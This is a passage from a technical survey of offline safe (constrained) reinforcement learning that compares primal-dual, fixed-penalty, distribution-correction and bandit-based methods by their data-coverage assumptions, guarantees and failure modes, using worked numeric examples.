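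C(chosen) ≤ U(chosen) ≤ U(π) ≤ C(π) + 2e.

Only the error for π appears on the right-hand side. Suppose policy A has an estimated cost of 3, give or take 0.2, and policy B has an estimated cost of 2, give or take 3. The upper bounds are 3.2 and 5, so the learner picks A. It may miss a better policy, but uncertainty about B can't make it choose a bad one. The data therefore only has to cover one good policy, a condition known as single-policy coverage.

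In the game, the policy player can use the same trick, because its task for given multipliers is to do nearly as well as the best permitted policy. The penalty player's task is different. Its regret against fixed multipliers λ is the average over rounds of

(λ − λ_t)(G(π_t) − τ).

The best permitted policy doesn't appear in this expression, so covering it with data doesn't help. The first factor can also have either sign, so overestimates and underestimates of G(π_t) can both be harmful. Suppose the game produces a policy U with C = 3 and G = 0.05, but the log contains so little data on it that the upper bound on G is 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the multiplier should fall, but the pessimistic estimate makes it rise. Hong and colleagues give this as the reason their algorithm still needs data on every policy, and Ko and colleagues describe the same obstacle.

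In principle, both players could use the same upper bounds. Suppose the log covers F and S well, and the upper bounds for U are 5 on the main cost and 0.3 on the constraint cost. U then looks worse than F, which has a main cost of 2 at the same constraint cost, so the game returns the usual mixture of F and S, with a main cost of 4.67. A mixture of F and U would have cost only 2.8, but the mixture of F and S is safe and as good as any policy the log supports. These bounds are hard to optimise computationally, because an upper bound depends on every state the policy reaches, and minimising it over all policies is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that FQI can solve.

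Wei and colleagues conjecture that all methods with adjustable multipliers require data that covers every policy. They cite a 2022 result that single-policy coverage isn't enough in offline two-player games. The conjecture looks too strong, since the short list of policies above is a counterexample when valid upper bounds are available. The linear-programming method of Ko and colleagues also adjusts multipliers, but it requires data that covers only an optimal policy.

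### Good coverage and the right value functions are not enough

The guarantee of Le and colleagues also requires Bellman completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound that rules out replacing it with realizability alone. The bound is for problems without constraints, but it also applies here because an unconstrained problem is a constrained one whose limits never bind.

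The learner makes one real decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group within a large set of intermediate states. States in the hidden group move on to X, which pays 1 per step, with probability α, and otherwise to Y, which pays nothing. The other intermediate states move to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The log samples all the intermediate states evenly. There are two possible worlds:

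| | Share of states in the hidden group | α | β | Logged moves to X | Logged moves to Z | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2 |

The overall frequencies are identical. The reward at Z would identify the world, but no policy can reach Z, so the log can omit it and still have good coverage. The learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once, which rarely happens in a small log when there are many states.

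Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^{1/3} rows of data, where S is the number of states. This holds even when the function class has just two members, one of which is correct for every policy, and no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the log. When the states are camera images, S is practically unlimited.

This log contains states no policy can reach, which real logs never do, but a second theorem covers data generated by policies. With such data, the number of rows must grow either as a power of S (up to logarithmic factors) or exponentially in the coverage constant or the horizon. This bound is weaker, but it still rules out a general guarantee that depends only on coverage and realizability.

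Completeness would avoid the problem, but it requires a much richer function class. In World 2, a one-step update of the World 1 function gives different values to states inside and outside the hidden group, so a complete class would need a function for every possible group. The other solution is to add a class of weight functions that describe which states policies visit, but this class must be similarly rich because the weights must also identify the group. With 1,000 intermediate states, half of them in the hidden group, the logarithm of the number of possible groups is about 690, and the data requirement grows in proportion to this logarithm.

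### The Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm

Hong and colleagues take the second route. They maximise reward, so the signs are switched here to express their method in terms of cost. In each round of their game, the policy player moves first and changes its policy gradually. It applies the exponentiated gradient rule to the action probabilities in each state, using each action's estimated penalised cost h as the loss. The penalty player then sees the policy and chooses its multiplier greedily. With one limit, that multiplier is either zero or B.

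Greedy penalties would make the original game swing between F and S, but here the policy moves in small steps. If F and S are two actions in a single decision and B = 30, then λ is 0 and the log-odds of F rise by 4η whenever the probability of F is below one third. When the probability is above one third, λ is 30 and the log-odds fall by 5η. The probability therefore hovers around one third, and λ is 30 in four rounds out of nine, so λ averages 13.33, the correct multiplier.

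To estimate h, the algorithm uses critics, which are Q-functions chosen by two criteria. A critic should roughly satisfy the Q-function recursion, and among the functions that do, it should make the current policy look as costly as possible compared with the logged actions. For the constraint cost this means minimising

2 × max over w in W of |average of w(s, a) × (f(s, a) − g − γf(s′, π))| − average of (f(s, π) − f(s, a)),

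where f(s, π) is the average of f over the policy's actions. W is the class of weight functions, meant to contain the ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data distribution. (The pseudocode has a plus sign in front of the last average for constraint costs. The minus sign, which the proofs and the practical version use, is the right one.)

Averaging the errors before taking their size removes the need for completeness. In the earlier two-state example, where FQE diverged, the function with value θ at A and 2θ at B has an error of −0.8θ at A and 0.2θ at B. Weighting these errors by the occupancy from A, which is 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B, gives an average of 0.1θ. Its size is smallest at θ = 0, the correct answer. Averaging also cancels chance variation in the next state, whereas squaring each error first would count that variation as error in f.

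Five assumptions support the main theorem:

- The function class contains the Q-functions of every policy, for the main cost and each constraint cost.
- Slater's condition holds with a known margin, φ/(1 − γ).
- The data cover every policy in the class.
- The weight functions are bounded.
- W contains the weights of an optimal policy.

Coverage here means a bound on the root mean square of the occupancy ratio over the data, which is a weaker requirement than a bound on the largest ratio. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, and otherwise matches the data, the largest ratio is 100 but the root mean square is only about 1.4.

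With B = 1 + 1/φ and enough rounds, the returned mixture is within about ε of the best main cost and of every limit, provided that the number of rows is at least of the order of

C₂² log(m|F||Π||W|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²),

where C₂ is the bound on the root mean square and |F|, |Π| and |W| are the sizes of the three classes. Halving the error takes four times the data, as in the 2019 theorem. Doubling the effective horizon takes 16 times as much, compared with 1,024 times before. Part of this improvement disappears if the safe policy's margin is a fixed amount of cumulative cost, because φ then shrinks as the horizon grows. With a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, φ is 0.005 and 1/φ² is 40,000. Doubling the horizon then takes 64 times the data.

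If W doesn't contain the optimal policy's weights, the algorithm can still compete with any policy whose weights are in W, but the data requirement grows like 1/ε⁴.

The claim to have dropped completeness needs a qualification. The theorem assumes that a separate evaluator gives the penalty player its estimates of G, with an error that shrinks at a rate depending only on coverage and the size of a class containing the true Q-function. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues extends to policy evaluation, which suggests that no evaluator can achieve this in general. Hong and colleagues give an example of an evaluator, but its error grows as the class gets further from completeness. The practical version uses weights for this step too. Ko and colleagues, a team that includes Hong and Tewari, later listed the algorithm as needing a W that contains the weights of every policy, which seems more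 accurate.

The practical version also lets W contain every function between zero and a constant, which makes the maximum easy to compute. But as implemented, this allows each row its own weight, so chance variation no longer cancels. The critic then partly minimises the average absolute error, which favours medians over means. Suppose half the rows come from a situation with a 10% chance of harm and half from one with a 30% chance. Minimising the maximum weighted error alone gives estimates of 0% and 40%. The overall average is right, but a policy that meets only the first situation would appear perfectly safe. This matters less in simulators with little randomness.

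Hong and colleagues' algorithm did better overall than Le and colleagues' on small random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. The data came from a mixture of the optimal policy and a uniformly random one, so this test doesn't show how well either method works when coverage is poor.

### Exact satisfaction through a stricter limit

The main theorem still allows a small constraint violation. To remove it, Hong and colleagues run the same algorithm with the stricter limit τ − η, where η is at least as large as the violation the analysis allows. A policy that exceeds this limit by at most η still satisfies the original limit τ.

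Lowering the limit raises the best main cost by the reduction times the multiplier. For F and S with B = 30, a tolerance of 0.1 and exact estimates, the largest possible excess was 0.006. Aiming for 0.094 instead of 0.1 raises the best main cost from 4.67 to 4.75. With the estimation errors assumed earlier, the bound on the excess was 0.073, so the target would have to be 0.027 and the main cost would rise to 5.64, nearly three quarters of the way to always playing S.

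Researchers tightened constraints in this way before applying the technique to offline learning. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses it with a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) bounds the lost reward at 2/((1 − γ)ξ) per unit of tightening, where ξ is the margin by which the safe policy meets its limit. Satisfying the constraint exactly can therefore lose a lot of reward when this margin is small.

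Hong and colleagues say that exact satisfaction needs no more data than approximate satisfaction, but this is true of their bounds only because the approximate bound already contains the factor 1/φ². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives separate bounds for a learner that can interact with the world. With S states, A actions and H steps, approximate satisfaction takes about SAH³/ε² samples, while exact satisfaction takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the margin. Both match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. In a 20-step problem with a margin of 2, exact satisfaction therefore takes about 100 times as many samples.

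The offline version adds the assumption that W also contains the weights of an optimal policy for a problem with tighter limits. The result holds with probability 1 − δ. The designer must also know that the log is large enough, but the required size depends on an unspecified constant and a coverage bound that nobody can compute from the log alone. If the log is too small, the chosen η may not cover the actual error.

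### A fixed penalty and a reference policy

Wei and colleagues avoid the multiplier update by fixing the penalty in advance. Their algorithm, WSAC (Weighted Safe Actor-Critic), needs a reference policy that it can query in any state, such as the controller already in use. If there isn't one, the designer can train a policy to imitate the log. In the report's convention, the method looks for a policy that minimises

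C(π) + λ × (the amount by which π's constraint cost exceeds the reference policy's, or zero if it doesn't),

with λ fixed and large. As in the previous algorithm, the critics are pessimistic relative to the data. (The paper calls its constraint critic "optimistic", but this means a high estimate of the cost.) A gradual policy player updates against them, and the method returns a uniform mixture of its policies.

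No step has to decide whether an intermediate policy is above or below the limit, so the data need to cover only the reference policy. With n rows, and if the function class contains the Q-functions of every policy and W contains the reference policy's weights, the mixture satisfies

main cost ≤ the reference policy's + error, and

constraint cost ≤ the reference policy's + error + 1/((1 − γ)λ),

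where the statistical part of the error shrinks like 1/√n. Costs here are averages per step. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,000, the last term is 0.01 per step, or 0.1 in cumulative cost. A larger λ lowers it, but also increases the range of the penalised cost, so the policy player generally needs more rounds. When the reference is the behaviour policy itself, its weights are all 1, so coverage is automatic.

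This guarantees that the learned policy does no worse than the reference policy, but not that it meets the limit unless the reference policy does. If the reference is F, a constraint cost of 0.3 is acceptable. In a small experiment with a limit of 0.1, WSAC found safe policies from logs whose behaviour policy was unsafe, which the theorem does not guarantee.

A very safe reference causes the opposite problem. With S as the reference, any accident risk counts as an excess, so every λ above 13.33 makes S the best choice. The main cost is then 6, although 4.67 is possible within the limit. Wei and colleagues note that using the optimal policy as the reference gives a near-optimal result, but a designer who can already query that policy has little need for the algorithm.

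The version with guarantees is even stricter because it applies the penalty to each action separately. It penalizes any action with a higher expected constraint cost than the reference policy's choice in the same state, even if the new policy reduces risk by as much elsewhere.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also start from a baseline policy, which they assume is safe. They add a shield, a filter that permits only provably safe actions, and build it from the dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states. The resulting policy is safe with high probability. In their experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. Because the shield protects against reaching unsafe states, it is better suited to preventing collisions than to keeping fuel use or brake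 wear within a budget.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' Constraints Penalized Q-learning gives up most of the theory but runs on continuous robot controls. They argue that limiting the constraint cost conflicts with keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour when half the log comes from an unsafe policy. In their tests of an alternative method that imposes both requirements, the two multipliers rose alternately and outweighed the reward.

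Their own method maximises reward, assumed to be non-negative, and has three steps.

1. It trains a cost critic Q_c by the usual regression, with an extra term that pushes up the values of unfamiliar actions until they exceed the limit. To find these actions, it trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses logged actions into a few numbers that should follow a standard normal distribution. It flags an action if the numbers deviate too far.
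2. It trains a reward critic Q_r on the target r + γ × Q_r(s′, a′), but replaces the future value with zero whenever Q_c(s′, a′) is above the limit.
3. It trains the policy to pick actions with a high Q_r, again counting those above the limit as zero.

An unfamiliar action therefore looks both dangerous and worthless, and the method has no multiplier to adjust. Xu and colleagues first tried using the inflated cost critic in an ordinary multiplier update, but it worked poorly. This fits the argument that the penalty player's update requires the real size of a violation.

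The inflation can spread to familiar actions. By their first theorem, the critic's value exceeds the true one by α/2 times the discounted sum of the ratio ν/π_β along the policy's path, where α is the strength of the push, ν is the distribution of flagged actions, and π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the limit is 30, as in their robot tests, and correctly flagged actions are at least 100 times as common under ν as in the log. Setting α = 0.6 then lifts all of them above the limit. But if the detector mistakenly flags an action that is equally common under ν and in the log, that action's estimate rises by 0.3 each time it is taken. At γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps taking such actions accumulates an extra 30, which uses up the whole limit before any real cost is counted.

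Xu and colleagues observed that the constraint cost sometimes ended up below the limit, which they attribute to actions wrongly flagged as over the limit. In the extreme case, every action in a state is flagged and given a value of zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from. This may have happened in two tests by Hong and colleagues with an ant-like robot, where the method incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward.

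Better detection wouldn't remove all the caution, because the method compares the limit with the expected future cost of each action in each state. On the icy slope, crossing has a 30% chance of an accident, so a limit of 0.1 always rules it out. Even with perfect estimates, the method can't use the lottery that crosses in one episode out of three.

The method can also fail by exceeding the limit, as it did by a factor of two to three on two navigation tasks in tests by Wei and colleagues. The theory doesn't rule this out. The first theorem assumes that every flagged action has some chance of appearing under the behaviour policy, so it covers rare actions but not ones the policy never takes. The second theorem's safety claim is about the critic's cost estimate, which bounds the true cost only if the critic doesn't underestimate it.

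### The assumptions compared

| Method | Policies the data must cover | Function class | Weight class | Other requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Every sequence of policies | Bellman complete | None | A policy with room under every limit | Near-optimal, limits approximately met |
| Hong and colleagues | Every policy | Q-functions of every policy | Optimal policy's weights | Known margin, accurate evaluator | Near-optimal, limits approximately met |
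| Hong and colleagues, stricter limit | Every policy | Q-functions of every policy | Also the weights for a tighter problem | Known margin, accurate evaluator | Near-optimal, limits met on average |
| Wei and colleagues | Reference policy | Q-functions of every policy | Reference policy's weights | A reference policy | About as good and as safe as the reference |
| Xu and colleagues | States the policy visits | Small regression errors | None | A detector for unfamiliar actions | Limit met on the critic's estimates |

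All the guarantees in the table hold with high probability or in the limit of long training. Ko and colleagues object that training the critics used in the methods of Hong and colleagues and Wei and colleagues requires minimising over one class of functions while maximising over another. This problem has no efficient general solution, so the neural-network versions only approximate the algorithms in the theorems.

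The weaker guarantee of Wei and colleagues is probably the most useful one for a designer with a trusted controller, because the logged data usually cover that controller well and its costs are already known. A designer without such a controller has to rely on the data covering policies that nobody has run.

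## Methods that correct the data distribution

The penalty player needs the constraint cost of every policy the game tries, so the logged data has to cover all of them. Another family of methods avoids this by solving the constrained problem as a linear program over occupancy measures. A learner can write every term of that program as an average over the logged data, without estimating the constraint cost of each intermediate policy.

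### The linear program over occupancy measures

The unknowns are the shares ν(s, a). With one limit, the program is

minimise Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a)

subject to Σ ν(s, a) g(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)τ,

Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) for every state s′,

and no share may be negative. Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The factor 1 − γ puts the limit on the same scale as the shares. The equations for each s′ are the Bellman flow constraints: the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, from the start of the episode or from earlier steps. Any ν that satisfies them belongs to a real policy, which picks action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ ν(s, a′).

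For the van with a limit of 0.25 on track crossings, let x be the share of (gate, track). The gate's total share is 0.1, so (gate, bridge) gets 0.1 − x and the step on the bridge gets 0.9(0.1 − x). The limit requires x ≤ 0.025. The main cost is 0.1 + 1.8(0.1 − x), which falls as x grows, so the best choice is x = 0.025. The main cost is then 0.235, or 2.35 after dividing by 1 − γ. The resulting policy crosses the track 0.025/0.1 = 25% of the time, and it is the random policy that no fixed weight λ could single out.

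### From shares to weights on logged rows

An offline learner doesn't know P, so it can't solve this program directly. The Lagrangian helps. Attach the multiplier λ to the limit and a multiplier V(s) to each state's flow equation. Collecting the terms that contain ν gives

L(ν; V, λ) = (1 − γ)(E[V(s₀)] − λτ) + Σ ν(s, a) e(s, a),

where e(s, a) = c(s, a) + λg(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

V acts as a value function, and e is the amount by which taking action a costs more than V predicts. Now write ν(s, a) = w(s, a) μ(s, a), where μ is the pair's share of the log and w is the density ratio. The last sum becomes the average over logged rows of

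w(s, a) × [c + λg + γV(s′) − V(s)],

with the logged next state standing in for the expectation. Neither P nor the behaviour policy appears any more.

These ratios are often much smaller than the weights of whole episodes. In the earlier example with twenty coin flips, a matching episode had a weight of about a million. If both options always lead to the same next choice, the ratio w is only 2 for each pair the policy uses.

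The multiplier's update now compares the average of w × g over the log with (1 − γ)τ. During training, w satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so this average may not equal the cost of any policy. The average needs to be accurate only at the solution, where w is a genuine ratio. Pairs that never occur in the log get no weight, so the search stays within the log's support.

For one fixed set of weights, the average has only ordinary sampling error. With 94,000 independent rows (the size of the driving dataset), weights up to 10, per-step costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the error in cumulative cost is below about 0.44 with 95% confidence. The 2019 bound for FQE requires about 46 billion rows to guarantee an error of at most 1. This comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding the right weights, and the methods below differ mainly in how they find them.

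### COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) turned the substitution into a practical algorithm. The paper maximises reward, so the signs are switched here. It adds α times the average of f(w) to the cost, where f is a convex function that is smallest at w = 1. This penalty keeps the solution close to the logged data.

The penalty also makes the best w easy to compute. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², which Lee and colleagues use on small problems, it is

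w(s, a) = max(0, 1 − e(s, a)/α).

An action whose cost equals V's prediction keeps its weight of 1. With α = 0.1, an action whose cost is 0.05 higher than predicted gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose cost is 0.1 higher gets a weight of 0. Only V and λ remain unknown, and solving a single convex problem gives both.

The best w is also unique for each λ, which removes the tie between F and S, as the entropy bonus of Lu and colleagues does. COptiDICE can therefore return a single stochastic policy, whereas the game had to choose at random among the policies from its rounds.

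Lee and colleagues found that a plain version, which compares the average of w × g with the limit, often broke the limit when they ran the policy. Their full version replaces that average with an upper bound. It looks for the reweighting of the logged rows that makes the policy's cost as high as possible, subject to two conditions: the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real log (a measure of how far two distributions differ) is at most ε, and the flow equations still hold. The answer is the minimum, over a number t ≥ 0 and a function χ of the state, of

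t log E[ exp( (w(g + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀)) / t ) ] + tε,

where E averages over the log. The function χ plays the same role for the reweighted log as V does for the original one.

Suppose a policy makes a single decision and chooses actions with the same probabilities as the policy that generated the log, so w is 1 everywhere, and 8% of rows have a constraint cost of 1. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case reweighting raises that share to about 12.1%. This is above the limit of 10%, so the multiplier increases, whereas it would have decreased without the reweighting.

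How much protection this gives depends on ε. For small ε, the margin is about √(2ε) standard deviations of the quantity being averaged. In their tests on small problems, Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1 divided by the number of episodes. For 50-step episodes, the resulting margin is 3.2 standard errors if all rows are independent, so the bound would rarely fail. If the rows within an episode are perfectly correlated, the margin is only 0.45 standard errors, and the bound would fail about a third of the time. The bound also treats w as exact and, like the bootstrap, can't account for harmful states that are missing from the log.

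The last step extracts a policy by weighted imitation of the logged actions. In practice the algorithm trains V, χ, λ and the policy network at the same time.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 tests on random problems with 50 states, 4 actions and a cost limit of 0.1, using between 10 and 2,000 logged episodes. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, slightly over the limit, the plain version and all the baselines clearly exceeded the limit. Staying close to the data helps performance but also reproduces the data's violations. Only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, though it lost some reward when data were scarce. The bound also reduced violations on simulated robots, but they searched over values of α for each robot. A designer without a simulator would have to choose α from estimates.

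### Weights that estimate the wrong cost

COptiDICE's way of training V works less well in large continuous problems than some rival approaches. Later methods therefore use semi-gradient updates, which treat V(s′) as a fixed target, as fitted Q iteration does. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that these updates improve performance but invalidate the cost estimate.

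The reason is that V no longer enforces the flow equations. In the simplified algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse, the weights instead average to 1 over the logged actions in each state. So w is π(a | s) divided by the behaviour policy's probability of the same action, with no correction for how often the new policy reaches the state. The average of w × g then gives the cost of taking the new policy's actions in the states the behaviour policy visits.

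Suppose the van's limit applies to bridge use, so the step on the bridge has a constraint cost of 1 and "always bridge" has G = 0.9. If the old drivers took the bridge on one trip in ten, that step makes up 0.9% of the discounted data but 9% of the new policy's time, so its correct weight is 10. Weighting by the ratio of action probabilities gives it a weight of 1, because the van has only one action on the bridge, and the estimate of G is 0.09. An estimate ten times too low would let the multiplier fall when it should rise. Kim and colleagues report that constrained learning with these weights completely fails to meet the limit.

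This criticism applies to the semi-gradient variants but not to the original COptiDICE, which has a different fault that may explain its weaker performance. It can give every action in a logged state a weight of zero. The imitation step then learns nothing about that state, so the policy has no guidance if it ends up there. The semi-gradient variants always give at least one action in each state a nonzero weight.

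Kim and colleagues still use the semi-gradient weights to learn the policy, but correct the estimate separately. Their algorithm, CORSDICE, solves the flow equations for a second ratio, w(s), which compares how often the new and old policies visit each state. In the example, w(s) is 10 on the bridge, and multiplying it by the action ratio of 1 gives the right answer. They also train an extra network to estimate an average, because computing it from single rows would bias it.

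The repair requires computing w(s) for the current policy, which is off-policy evaluation, so the multiplier again depends on estimates for intermediate policies. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this drawback in their derivation. Staying close to the logged actions should make this less of a problem than in the game, but small differences in action can still lead to poorly covered states after many steps.

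### A good ratio and a bad policy

Weighted imitation is itself a weak point. The two-state problem in which Ko and colleagues prove that it can fail shows why. (They maximise reward, and the example is easier to follow that way.) An episode is a single decision in state c or state r, with equal probability. Nothing matters in c. In r, action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns nothing. The log contains all four state-action pairs equally often on average, and there are two candidate policies:

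| Policy | Chance of action 0 in c | Chance of action 1 in r | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1/14 |

The learned weights describe an optimal policy that always takes action 1 in r and almost always takes action 0 in c. Someone who knew the data distribution could recover that policy exactly, but imitation has to choose between the two candidate policies. Each row with action 0 in c favours the bad policy by the same amount as each row with action 1 in r favours the good one, so the choice depends on which kind of row is more common in the log.

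Ko and colleagues prove that imitation picks the bad policy with probability at least 1/4 for any log size. In fact the probability approaches 1/2 as the log grows, because exact ties become rarer. (The weights in the construction also change slightly with the size of the log.)

The failure depends on a policy class that ties the two states together. A policy with separate probabilities for each state would correctly learn what to do in r from r's rows alone. Neural networks are in between, since they share parameters across states but can usually tell two states apart. So the result shows that good weights can produce a bad policy, but not how often they do in practice.

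### Keeping the policy as a variable

The algorithm of Ko and colleagues, PDOCRL, avoids the extraction step by optimising the policy together with the weights. In the linear program, ν has two jobs: it weights the logged rows and it determines the policy. They split it into two copies that must be equal, and write the second copy as the time that flows into each state multiplied by π(a | s). In terms of cost, the resulting Lagrangian is

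L(w, π; Q, λ) = (1 − γ)(Q(s₀, π) − λτ) + average of w(s, a) × [c + λg + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a)],

where Q(s, π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. One side chooses w and π to make L small, and the other chooses Q and λ to make it large. The algorithm looks for a saddle point, or equilibrium, between them.

This works because L equals (1 − γ) times the true Lagrangian, C(π) + λ(G(π) − τ), when either w is the true ratio for π or Q is π's true Q-function for the cost c + λg, even if the other is wrong.

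The first side can therefore play the best permitted policy, π*, with its true ratio, which keeps L at or below (1 − γ)C(π*). If the first side plays a policy π̂, the other side can respond with π̂'s true Q-function, which makes L reflect π̂'s true costs. At a saddle point, the Lagrangian of π̂ is at most C(π*) for every multiplier up to the cap. If the cap is large enough, π̂ is then an optimal policy that meets its limits.

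The data only need to cover an optimal policy, because they only have to support the first move. The second move requires a function class that contains the Q-functions of the policies the algorithm might choose.

### Spurious saddle points

Without those Q-functions, a bad policy can be part of a saddle point. In an example by Ko and colleagues, going left from the start leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. Going right leads to a second choice, where left leads to a reward of 2 per step and right leads to no reward. With γ = 0.5, going left and going right then left are both worth 1, while going right twice is worth 0.

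Suppose the only available occupancy measure is that of the policy that goes left, and the only available Q-functions are the optimal one and its multiples. The class then contains an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal Q-functions. But the policy that goes left never reaches the second choice, so L doesn't depend on what any policy does there. The optimal Q-function values the first right turn at 1, which is correct only if the best action follows. The policy that goes right twice therefore looks optimal, and neither side can improve on its choice.

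Ko and colleagues remove such solutions by requiring the class to contain, for every policy, the Q-functions of the main cost c and of c + Bg for each limit. They set B = 1 + 1/φ, where φ is the known margin in Slater's condition, here measured per step. In the example, this adds the bad policy's own Q-function, which gives the policy a value of zero and so shows that it is bad. Penalising f(w) is another remedy, but they note that an earlier analysis with such a penalty needed an amount of data proportional to 1/ε⁴ or more.

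With this condition, W (the class of weights) containing an optimal policy's ratio, and enough rounds, the returned mixture is within ε of the best main cost and of every limit, per step and with high probability, where ε is of the order of

C* (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √(log(m|W||Π||Q|/δ) / n).

C* is a known bound on the weights in W, and m is the number of limits. The classes of weights, policies and Q-functions have sizes |W|, |Π| and |Q|. Halving the error takes four times as much data, as does doubling C* at the same error. The error bound is uniform over all three classes, so the algorithm can safely reuse the log in every round, though the proof assumes that the log's rows are independent.

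The implementation departs from the theorem by returning the last policy instead of a mixture, capping w at 10, and replacing the starting state with an average over all logged states. The last change alters the problem because a policy could meet the limit when started from a typical logged state but exceed it from the real start. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain how the implementation performs.

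### Linear and convex versions

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, had already obtained a guarantee from coverage of an optimal policy, under the stronger assumption that the Markov decision process is linear. In a linear Markov decision process, d known features describe each state-action pair, and both the costs and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Every Q-function is then linear in them too, so a suitable function class is known in advance.

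Their algorithm replaces the occupancy measure with its average feature vector, which has only d numbers, and considers only weighted combinations of the logged features. It can then estimate what it needs for all such combinations at once. An earlier algorithm needed fresh data for every step of an inner loop, so its data requirement grew like 1/ε⁴. For a per-step error of ε, Hong and Tewari need a number of rows of the order of

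C*² d³ / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The result is again a uniform mixture over rounds. With stricter limits and data that cover two policies instead of one, the mixture meets the original limits exactly.

The d³ matters when there are no compact features. An 8×8 grid with four actions satisfies the linearity assumption if each of its 256 state-action pairs has its own feature, but then d³ is about 17 million. For camera images, the designer would need features in which the environment is linear, and that is hard to confirm from the log.

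A 2024 method by Zhang, Peng and colleagues covers convex problems, in which the objective can be a convex function of the occupancy measure instead of a weighted sum. According to Ko and colleagues, it also needs data on only an optimal policy and is computationally efficient. But it requires the data distribution or a reference policy, and an additional function class that must contain a suitable member for every weight function in W.

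### What the designer gets

| Method | What it returns | Policies the data must cover | Information about the constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 game | Mixture over rounds | Every sequence of policies | FQE estimate for the mixture |
| COptiDICE | One random policy | No finite-data theorem | Upper bound for the weights |
| CORSDICE | One random policy | No finite-data theorem | Estimate for the learned ratios |
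| PDOCRL | Mixture in theory, last policy in the code | An optimal policy | Theorem with an unspecified constant |
| Linear version | Mixture over rounds | An optimal policy | Theorem with an unspecified constant |

Lee and colleagues criticise the 2019 game for relying on a cost estimate with no safeguard against error, solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, and handling only discrete actions. These criticisms are fair, but COptiDICE doesn't guarantee that its policy meets the cost limits either. Its upper bound on cost applies to the weights, while the designer deploys a network trained to imitate them, and that network's cost can differ. On shared robot benchmarks, COptiDICE exceeded its limits on average.

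The theorems for PDOCRL and the linear version don't provide a usable certificate, because the constant is unspecified and nobody can check the coverage from the log. The earlier guarantee of Hong and colleagues has the same problems. A designer could still run FQE on held-out episodes, which would need data on only the final policy instead of every policy tried during training.

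## Choosing penalties with a bandit algorithm and no separate evaluation

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) keeps the 2019 game but reduces the computation each round takes. Its algorithm, O3SRL, still alternates between choosing a policy and choosing a penalty, but it never runs FQE. It uses a bandit algorithm to choose each penalty from a short list.

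Chemingui and colleagues give two reasons for dropping FQE. One is that the 2019 algorithm takes too much computation, with six runs of FQI or FQE in each round even when there is only one limit. This is a fair complaint, but the penalty update needs only two of those runs. For very large problems, Le and colleagues had already suggested noisy updates of both the policy and its evaluation that take less computation.

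The other reason Chemingui and colleagues give is that evaluation errors can grow exponentially over the rounds. They don't derive this, and it looks wrong. Each run of FQE starts afresh from the log, so an error in one round affects the next only through the multiplier. In the error bound for the 2019 game, FQE contributes (2 + B) times its largest error, regardless of the number of rounds. Errors can grow exponentially within a single run of FQE if the function class isn't Bellman complete, but that can happen with any Q-function trained on its own predictions, including the one inside O3SRL's policy learner.

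### Penalties as slot machines

O3SRL maximises reward, so the signs are switched here. In each round, it replaces the main cost of every logged row with

c + λ(g − (1 − γ)τ)

and gives the relabelled log to an ordinary offline learner. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of (1 − γ)τ is τ, so a policy's cumulative cost on the new labels is exactly its Lagrangian L(π, λ).

Chemingui and colleagues first analyse a general version that can use any no-regret rule for λ. Their first theorem says that the average policy and the average penalty form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than

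ε = ε_RL(n) + R_T/T

by deviating. Here ε_RL(n) is the offline learner's error with n rows, and R_T is the penalty player's total regret after T rounds. This version still needs an estimate of each policy's constraint cost.

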